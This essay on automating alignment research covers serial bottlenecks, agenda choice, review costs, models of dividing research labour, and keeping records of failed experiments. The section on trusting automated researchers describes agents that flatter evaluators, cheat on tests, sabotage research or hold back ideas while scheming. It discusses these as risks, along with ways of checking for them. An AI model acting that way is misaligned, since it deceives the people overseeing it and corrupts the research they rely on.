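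Nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, uses Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry as examples, both taken from Nate Soares of MIRI. Both seem to have needed one person to think for years in a row. But they are famous successes, and they don't prove that a large group couldn't have found another route. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other factor in his essay. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

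Agents can sometimes save time by preparing for every likely result of a step before the actual result arrives. With three plausible results at each of four stages, this means preparing for 81 combinations, which would be far too wasteful for people but might be practical for agents. It works only if someone can list the possible results in advance, and such a list will usually leave out new concepts.

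Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* distinguishes constraints that would slow an acceleration in research from those that would prevent it. It also describes gains that don't come from adding more agents. AI researchers might develop better research taste much faster than people do, and they presumably wouldn't leave to start rival companies.

Separate agendas can proceed in parallel, but each has steps that must be done in order. An agenda that people ignore until AI agents arrive has to start from the beginning, while an older one may already be several steps along. Early choices can therefore give some agendas a head start that extra labour can't fully erase.

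### Unfinished agendas as seeds

Abundant AI labour is a reason to begin agendas that people could not finish themselves. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even a very incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt for a future AI doing research, so that people would rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to develop. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have no near-term use, and less to interpretability.

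Nesov also argued that human research culture matters most during a limited period, while people still direct AI systems or roughly aligned systems are still trying to help. During that period, the ideas that happen to be available influence what those systems work on. A superintelligent system with stable goals would no longer let such accidents affect its development. If he is right, approaching automation makes the current choice of agendas more important, because the period in which people can influence later research will soon end.

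The urn model gives some support to the idea that an agenda's first few papers could matter more than the next thousand, because in the model an agenda with no past projects never attracts one. The evidence from real agents is indirect. August's human ideas made no measurable difference, but the agents already had a large literature to read. A seed should help more where little literature exists, but nobody has tested this.

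In one reply, a commenter called Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of about ten. A half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but the same hours could go into making current systems safer or into policy. If the agenda is fundamentally wrong, giving it to future AIs might also entrench bad ideas. Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification.

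Another commenter thought the most valuable things to hand over were a way to check an approach and information about whether it could ever work. Both suggestions would reduce the risk of entrenchment. A paper that only argues for an approach gives an agent reason to continue with it, while one that sets out the problem, lists failed attempts and describes a result that would refute the approach gives the agent grounds to drop it.

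### Who decides what the agents work on

An early agenda is useful only if someone gives agents the time to develop it. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, expected AI companies' agents to pursue only directions respected by the companies' leaders or chosen by agents those leaders trusted. He concluded that researchers should make their agendas credible and widely understood now, and put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort.

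John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company is far ahead of the others and that outside researchers can pursue their own agendas as long as one company keeps selling access to its best models. Lucas Teixeira replied that once research is automated, companies will probably keep more of their computing power for themselves. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their most capable models altogether. If progress accelerated enough, being 90 days behind could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

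Wentworth also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back. Joe Carlsmith partly agrees in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, since many alignment experiments need much less computing power than experiments on AI capabilities. He makes an important exception for the case where ordinary pretraining produces scheming models, because researchers might then have to test many different ways of pretraining a model.

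Such tests would cost far more than the agents' work in running them. One of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Ten runs of that size for each of ten agendas would take two million GPU-hours, or $4 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. That is more than twenty times the $176,000 cost of the agents' work. Cheap labour therefore helps most with agendas that need only small experiments, and people would still have to choose among the expensive ones.

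### Judging ten times as many results

Human judgement is harder to scale up than experiments. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, predicted in March that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He was much less optimistic about AI turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it. He expected AI to perhaps double people's productivity at this, with no sudden leap within 18 months. He thought deciding which directions deserve work would probably be the last part to automate.

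Africa concluded that choosing good directions becomes more valuable as carrying them out becomes easier. On this view, automation would increase the influence of early framings, because agents would pursue each one much further. His forecast is partly a judgement based on conversations with researchers, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalising questions thin.

Review can cost more than research. In August, a team of agents tried about 150 methods on each failure. Suppose ten agendas each produced 150 results that no program could score. If an expert spent two hours reviewing each result at $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $450,000.

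Agents could do some of the reviewing, and Leike's proposal relied on ideas being easier to evaluate than to produce. In the replies to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argued that people often make mistakes in cryptography but still find it easier to recognise a good system than to invent one. Another replied with a guess that designing the encryption standard AES had taken perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and pointed out that nobody knows how to prove AES secure. Both could be right, since evaluating one proposal may be easy only after years of learning what to look for.

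Leike added that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because more computing power can produce more proposals. Suppose 1% of proposals are good, and reviewers accept 20% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would accept about 2 good ones and 50 bad ones, so only 4% of the accepted proposals would be good. Abundant labour can make up for the good proposals they reject, since they would accept about 200 good ones out of 100,000, but they would also accept about 5,000 bad ones, and the share of good ones would still be 4%. If reviewers accepted just 0.1% of the bad proposals, about two-thirds of the accepted ones would be good.

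### Whether people can trust the first automated researchers

Ten agendas provide little protection if the agents working on all of them share a serious flaw. Carlsmith describes several ways people could fail to get good alignment research from agents capable of it. The agents might flatter the biases of whoever evaluates them, or cheat on the test. People might also not know how to interpret the results. An agent that was scheming could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.

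Guarding against sabotage would require a higher standard of review. Carlsmith compares such review to checking an employee's code. A reviewer may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so the reviewer also needs some evidence about what the employee is trying to do. For AI systems, that evidence would come from studying how they behave in many situations and looking at their internal computations.

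Later automated work therefore can't easily replace early work on these problems, because people would need the results before they could trust the agents to do it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy automated researchers will take much more empirical research of the kind done today, but no major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train agents on and few experts to give them feedback. Today's papers could influence later agents as examples of good research, even if the agendas behind those papers fail.

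People who favour automation disagree about how to divide their effort. One commenter on Leike's post thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing alignment directly. Another gave about a 30% probability to the view that people should focus on making the most progress once models can do alignment research, because most of the danger comes afterwards.

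### Using experiments to repair conceptual mistakes

Carlsmith's plan depends on distinguishing empirical from conceptual research by how people evaluate the work. In empirical research, people can test a hypothesis against data and new experiments. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor mathematics can settle the question by the time people need an answer, so they can only think and argue about it. Relativity required new concepts, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions. Deciding which threats matter most, or whether the evidence shows that a system is safe enough to use, is usually conceptual research.

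People have a strong record of reaching agreement in the natural sciences and a much weaker one in philosophy and forecasting. This is why Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. He suggests experiments such as these:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
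- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, and measure whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.
- Train a model only on data from before a certain date, and score its forecasts of what happened next.

Agents could also study how skills carry over from easy problems to hard ones. If a model trained on the easiest physics problems does well on harder ones that people can still check, this is some evidence that it will do well on problems they can't check.

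Whether this labour could repair a mistaken agenda depends on the mistake. Experiments can directly correct a mistake that leads to false predictions about existing models. For example, if an agenda assumes that models can't tell when someone is testing them, agents can check this. Some conceptual claims also become testable as AI improves. Carlsmith gives the example of deceptive alignment, which people discussed in theory before they had models to test parts of it on.

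Assumptions that everyone shares are harder to correct. The experiment with philosophical arguments can include only mistakes that someone already recognises, so a reviewer could find all of them and still accept a false assumption that the whole field shares.

An experiment can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Both results were repeatable, so repeating the measurements wouldn't show which was right. According to the reader, one of them rested on a false assumption. It had apparently measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between two cells, which can happen before the cells reabsorb it.

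Carlsmith replied that experiments could test this explanation once someone had proposed it. The reader answered that people can check an insight that an AI offers, but can't check its claim that a paper is missing nothing. This seems right, and it limits what empirical labour can fix. Adding agents helps only if some of them question the false assumption, and copies of one model may all take it for granted.

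Africa identifies another important disagreement, over whether several independent lines of evidence are enough to judge an AI system's safety. If they are, researchers may be able to avoid most of the difficult conceptual work by gathering more evidence. They can't avoid that work if aligning a superintelligent system requires an argument that people can't follow. Even if the evidence is enough, someone has to decide whether the lines of evidence are independent.

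### When early choices wash out

Early choices should matter least for agendas whose experiments need few resources and whose results a program can score reliably. Agents can pursue many such agendas at once and return to abandoned ones with each new model. This holds only if people can trust the agents, and if those who control the computing power are willing to use some of it for directions they don't favour.

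Early choices should matter most where an agenda needs a long sequence of steps, or where only experts can tell good work from bad. They also matter more when an agenda rests on a mistaken assumption that the agents have learned from people, since extra agents may repeat it.

Whether early human work on an agenda matters can depend on how much time AI agents will have to work on it. Suppose an agenda needs two years of serial work, however many agents join in. If trustworthy agents arrive five years before anyone builds a system that could do irreversible harm, people can neglect the agenda today and lose little. If the agents arrive only one year before, people have to do half of the serial work themselves and choose the agenda before they know whether it is the right one.

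## Keeping rival agendas and records of failure

Cheap AI labour makes it affordable to pursue several agendas at once, but agents that each choose the most promising agenda may all choose the same one. Philosophers of science have used models to study when a field does better if some members work on an option that looks less promising, and when this wastes effort.

### When a less promising option deserves researchers

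Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They could use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agreed that a single chemist had a better chance with X-rays. So every chemist chose X-rays, and they never found the structure because only guesswork would have revealed it.

Kitcher worked out how a community should divide its people to have the best chance of success. In one version, a method with n people succeeds with probability:

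p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If there are N people in total and at most one of the two methods can work, the number who should use the better method is:

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / (2k)

For example, suppose there are 100 chemists, X-rays have a potential of 60%, guesswork has a potential of 30%, and k is 0.05. The best division is 57 chemists on X-rays and 43 on guesswork, which gives an 83% chance of finding the structure. If all 100 use X-rays, the chance is 60%, because the last few dozen add almost nothing. With only 10 chemists, the formula assigns more than 10 to X-rays, so all of them should use X-rays. The case for working on the weaker option is therefore stronger when there are more researchers.

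Selfish motives can produce nearly the same division. Suppose each chemist wants a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will switch to guesswork because it has fewer competitors. In the example, they settle at 72 on X-rays and 28 on guesswork, with an 81% chance of success.

Automated researchers don't compete for prizes, and copies of one model reading the same leaderboard will probably rank the options alike. But the company running them can assign their work, like the "philosopher-monarch" Kitcher imagined directing all of science. Unlike that monarch, though, no company can see the true merits of every theory.

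Kitcher's second version assumes that a method makes little progress until enough people work on it. A method reaches only 2.8% of its potential with a tenth of the people it can use, and 50% with half of them. Nobody gains by being the first to leave the popular method, so prize-seekers can get stuck on it. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory whose director could move the whole group at once.

Time pressure weakens the case for dividing people. Kitcher also considered two rival theories, one of them true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Splitting the community is better than putting everyone on the likelier theory if:

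p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

In this formula, p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it. u₁ is the value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the question by pursuing both theories. If the theories' probabilities are 60% and 40% and p is 50%, splitting is better whenever u₂ is more than 40% of u₁. If their probabilities are 90% and 10%, splitting is never better.

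These results depend on strong assumptions, including that scientists know each method's chance of success. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a research summary that discusses Ryan Muldoon's joint work on these models, slightly weakening two of Kitcher's key assumptions leads to qualitatively different behaviour. The models support dividing researchers among methods more strongly than they support any particular division.

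### How shared results can mislead a group

Kitcher's chemists knew how promising each method was. Researchers usually have to learn this from experiments. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman showed that sharing every result can make them abandon a good option too early.

He began with four medical researchers who give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. The two optimists test it, and the two pessimists keep using the old treatment, so they learn nothing about the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it. Each of these results has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. After all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it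 again and they never correct the mistake.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment about a 56% chance. She would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups:

1. The old option succeeds 50% of the time, and everyone knows this. The new option succeeds 50.1% of the time, but researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
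2. Each researcher starts with a random belief about which rate is correct.
3. In each round, every researcher tries the option they think is better 1,000 times. Only trials of the new option provide information.
4. Each researcher uses Bayes' rule to update their belief from their own results and those of the people they are linked to.
5. The simulation ends when everyone has abandoned the new option, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

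The update in step 4 multiplies a researcher's odds that the new option is better by (0.501/0.499)^(successes − failures). A batch with 490 successes and 510 failures reduces the odds by about 8%. Even if the new option has a 50.1% success rate, about 46% of batches this size will have fewer than 500 successes and so reduce the odds.

Zollman compared a circle, in which each researcher sees two neighbours' results, with a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results. Researchers in the circle found the better option more often but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of up to six people, and those with fewer links were generally slower but more reliable. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched options in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. In a sparse network, an unlucky result misleads only a few people,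 and the others continue to produce evidence.

The model has two limits when applied to AI agents. Varied starting beliefs keep some of its researchers on the new option, and sparse links only preserve that variety, so separating identical agents that all start with the same favourite may achieve little. The model also assumes that evidence points to the truth on average, so it offers no protection against a benchmark that consistently measures the wrong thing.

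### The benefit is limited to hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings. For groups of ten, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, the better option looks worse in only about 5% of 1,000-trial batches.

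Larger groups also benefited less from limited communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and needed an average of 20 rounds. The circle found it in every run but needed an average of 1,977 rounds. A company with hundreds of agents on one clear question would therefore gain almost nothing by separating them. The circle's advantage grew when researchers ran fewer trials in each round, because they updated their beliefs on weaker evidence. An agent that drops a direction after one noisy training run is closer to this case.

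*Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) used a different kind of model and also found that diversity and learning from others helped only on sufficiently difficult problems. Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that the remedy is odd because it reduces communication exactly when good data are scarce. They preferred researchers who are stubborn or exploratory and keep testing both options. In a related model, groups whose members often tried the option they thought was worse did better with full communication. Full communication also helped in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which some members only wanted to persuade others of their view. This finding could matter if a few agents misreport their results.

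Stomach ulcers are the usual historical example of harmful communication. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he used a stain that was unsuitable for the bacteria that cause ulcers. Philosophers have often written that his study led the field to drop the correct theory, that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

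*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examined 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while the string "acid" appeared in 145. Most researchers therefore seem to have abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer's study. Radomski and colleagues add that wide circulation also exposes an error to more critics, and that other historical examples may be hard to find. Their search covered only one database, but it leaves Zollman's mechanism without its best-known real example.

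The more robust lesson is that a group needs diversity for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly different aids to group problem-solving, including sparse networks, noisy communication and individuals who are slow to change their behaviour, work by maintaining that temporary diversity. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the same mechanisms do harm if they stop a field from agreeing promptly on a successful theory. In a later version of Zollman's model, groups that were both sparsely connected and very stubborn often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

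### Measures for automated research

A company could reserve part of its computing budget for minority agendas, so that they keep their share even in weeks when they compare poorly with the leading agenda. Kitcher's second version suggests concentrating this reserve on a few agendas. Suppose the company reserves 100 agents, and each minority agenda can use up to 100. Putting ten agents on each of ten agendas would bring each one to 2.8% of its potential, while putting fifty on each of two would bring both to 50%. The company could move the reserve to different agendas later.

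To choose projects within the reserve, it could adapt the rule that Xu and colleagues used for human researchers:

value = promise − λ × similarity to the closest project already chosen

A higher λ puts more weight on variety. The rule uses the closest project because an average over all projects could hide a near-duplicate.

Anthropic's April experiment, which used a team of nine agents with different directions, is the closest researchers have come to trying a reserved budget. The agents pursued different methods, but they all worked on the same problem and were measured by the same score. Neither Anthropic study reserved budgets for agendas based on different views of what the problem is.

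Teams could also work separately at first and open a shared forum later. This would keep early bad luck from spreading between teams while still letting them share good methods later. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' single run without a forum or leaderboard, which scored somewhat lower than the run with both. That run doesn't test a delay, because its agents never got a forum. A delay is most useful if the teams start from different ideas.

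Some agents could work without the standard literature survey. Chen and colleagues also tested leaving it out, and agents appeared to do better with the survey, but again they had only single runs. A company would probably accept a lower average score from agents without the survey if they sometimes found something the others missed. But the August study found no link between broader search and better scores, so there is little evidence that they would do so on well-studied problems. These agents would also retain much of the literature from training.

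The remaining measure is to re-derive an agenda's assumptions at regular intervals. A fresh group of agents would get the original question and the raw data, but not the accepted conclusions, and would work out what must be true for the usual interpretation of the agenda's main results to hold. For a test that found no deception, one such assumption is that the test can detect deception. The agents could check this on a model deliberately trained to deceive. A similar check could have helped with Palmer's study, since an earlier paper he cited had warned about the stain. Neither Anthropic study included a regular review of this kind. Using different prompts or a mixture of models might make the agents less likely to share the original mistake.

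### What a record of a dead end should contain

Keeping every agenda running forever would be too expensive, so a field also needs to stop work in a way that lets someone restart it. A useful record contains the hypothesis, the setup, the result, the suspected cause and the conditions under which to try again. Wen and colleagues supplied all five when they described their attempt to use one of the agents' methods in production:

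| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Estimating which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong will improve the training of a production model |
| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4, data on which chat replies people find helpful, and Anthropic's production training system |
| Result | A gain of half a point, which was within the noise |
| Suspected cause | Asking the model for a single letter, A or B, gave preferences too weak to correct many labels |
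| When to retry | When someone can measure preferences better, for example by letting the model reason first or by using the probabilities it assigns to longer answers |

A record should separate the suspected cause from the result, because Wen and colleagues measured the gain but only guessed at the reason for it. It should also say how many attempts researchers made and how carefully they tuned them. If it doesn't say under what conditions the method should be retried, a later agent might conclude that estimating label errors doesn't work on large models.

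People rarely record failures. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments that an American research programme had approved and run. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results. They were also 60 points more likely to be written up at all, which means many null results were lost before any journal could reject them.

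Researchers report failed hypotheses much more often when the incentives change. Some psychology journals accept a study on the basis of its plan, before anyone knows the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of these papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

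Automated researchers can record their failures with almost no effort. Wen and colleagues built an archive for their agents in 2026. The agents posted findings and saved copies of their code in storage outside their computing environments, so they couldn't delete the records by accident. The researchers tried three ways of giving agents access to the findings: a keyword search, a search tool on a remote server, and a complete copy in each agent's workspace. The complete copy worked best. Agents mostly typed keywords into the search tools, but the complete copy let them browse and find results they wouldn't have known to search for.

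This archive served one team working on one problem. In an archive shared by many laboratories, an agent would also have to judge whether someone else's failed experiment was similar enough to its own plan to matter. Wen and colleagues suggest using the logs as a searchable record and as training data for later agents. Searching seems safer for keeping research diverse, because a company can withhold the archive from some agents and let them retry directions recorded as failures. Withholding that information is harder once every copy of the model has learned it from the logs.

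### Diluted effort and weak ideas

Dividing people too early can lower the chance of success. In the example with 10 chemists, the chance is 24% if all of them work on X-rays and 20% if they are split evenly.

The argument for keeping rival agendas can also be used to justify supporting almost anything. If guesswork had a potential of only 1%, Kitcher's formula would still assign it 9 of the 100 chemists. Those 9 would raise the community's chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point, and could probably do more good on a different problem. People running a minority agenda should therefore say in advance what result would justify increasing their support and what result would justify ending it. This is harder for conceptual agendas than for agendas whose results a program can score.

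Records of failure have the opposite danger, because they can lead agents to abandon a direction that deserved another attempt. Suppose a good direction fails on a first attempt 60% of the time because of bad settings or faulty code. If agents avoid anything with one recorded failure, they will lose 60% of good directions. If they wait for three independent failures, they will lose about 22%, but they will also put up to three times as much effort into directions that don't work. A 60% failure rate is not extreme, since the best agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' replication study failed about that often even with the original code, data and trained model.

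### The dispute over *Perceptrons*

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is the best-known case of a negative result that may have closed a research direction too early. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, was an early neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting one layer of connections. Minsky and Papert proved that such machines have severe limits. For example, a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even only if at least one of its units takes input from every point.

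The proofs were correct, but they covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgement that the extension to more layers would be "sterile", and they called testing this judgement an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation for training networks with several layers, which can solve the odd-or-even problem.

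The book is commonly said to have stopped most research on neural networks for over a decade. Minsky and Papert rejected this in their expanded 1988 edition, arguing that progress had almost halted before 1969 because the field lacked good theories. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran argued that the growing funding and authority of the rival symbolic approach led people to read the proofs as a reason to abandon neural networks. Some researchers carried on, including Kunihiko Fukushima, who published a network with many layers in 1980. Hooker attributes much of the delay to unsuitable hardware.

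The book's effect is therefore uncertain, as is that of Palmer's study. But Minsky and Papert clearly proved less than many people concluded from their work. A good record would have limited the failure to single-layer networks and listed a way to train more layers as the condition for trying again. Minsky and Papert did state the open question, though, so writing down the conditions isn't enough if readers remember only the negative result.

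Developers could test whether AI agents make the same mistake. They could give one group of agents a record of a method that failed on a small model, and give another group the same record with the conditions for retrying the method. Both groups would then get a larger model on which the method works, and the developers could count how many agents in each group try the method.
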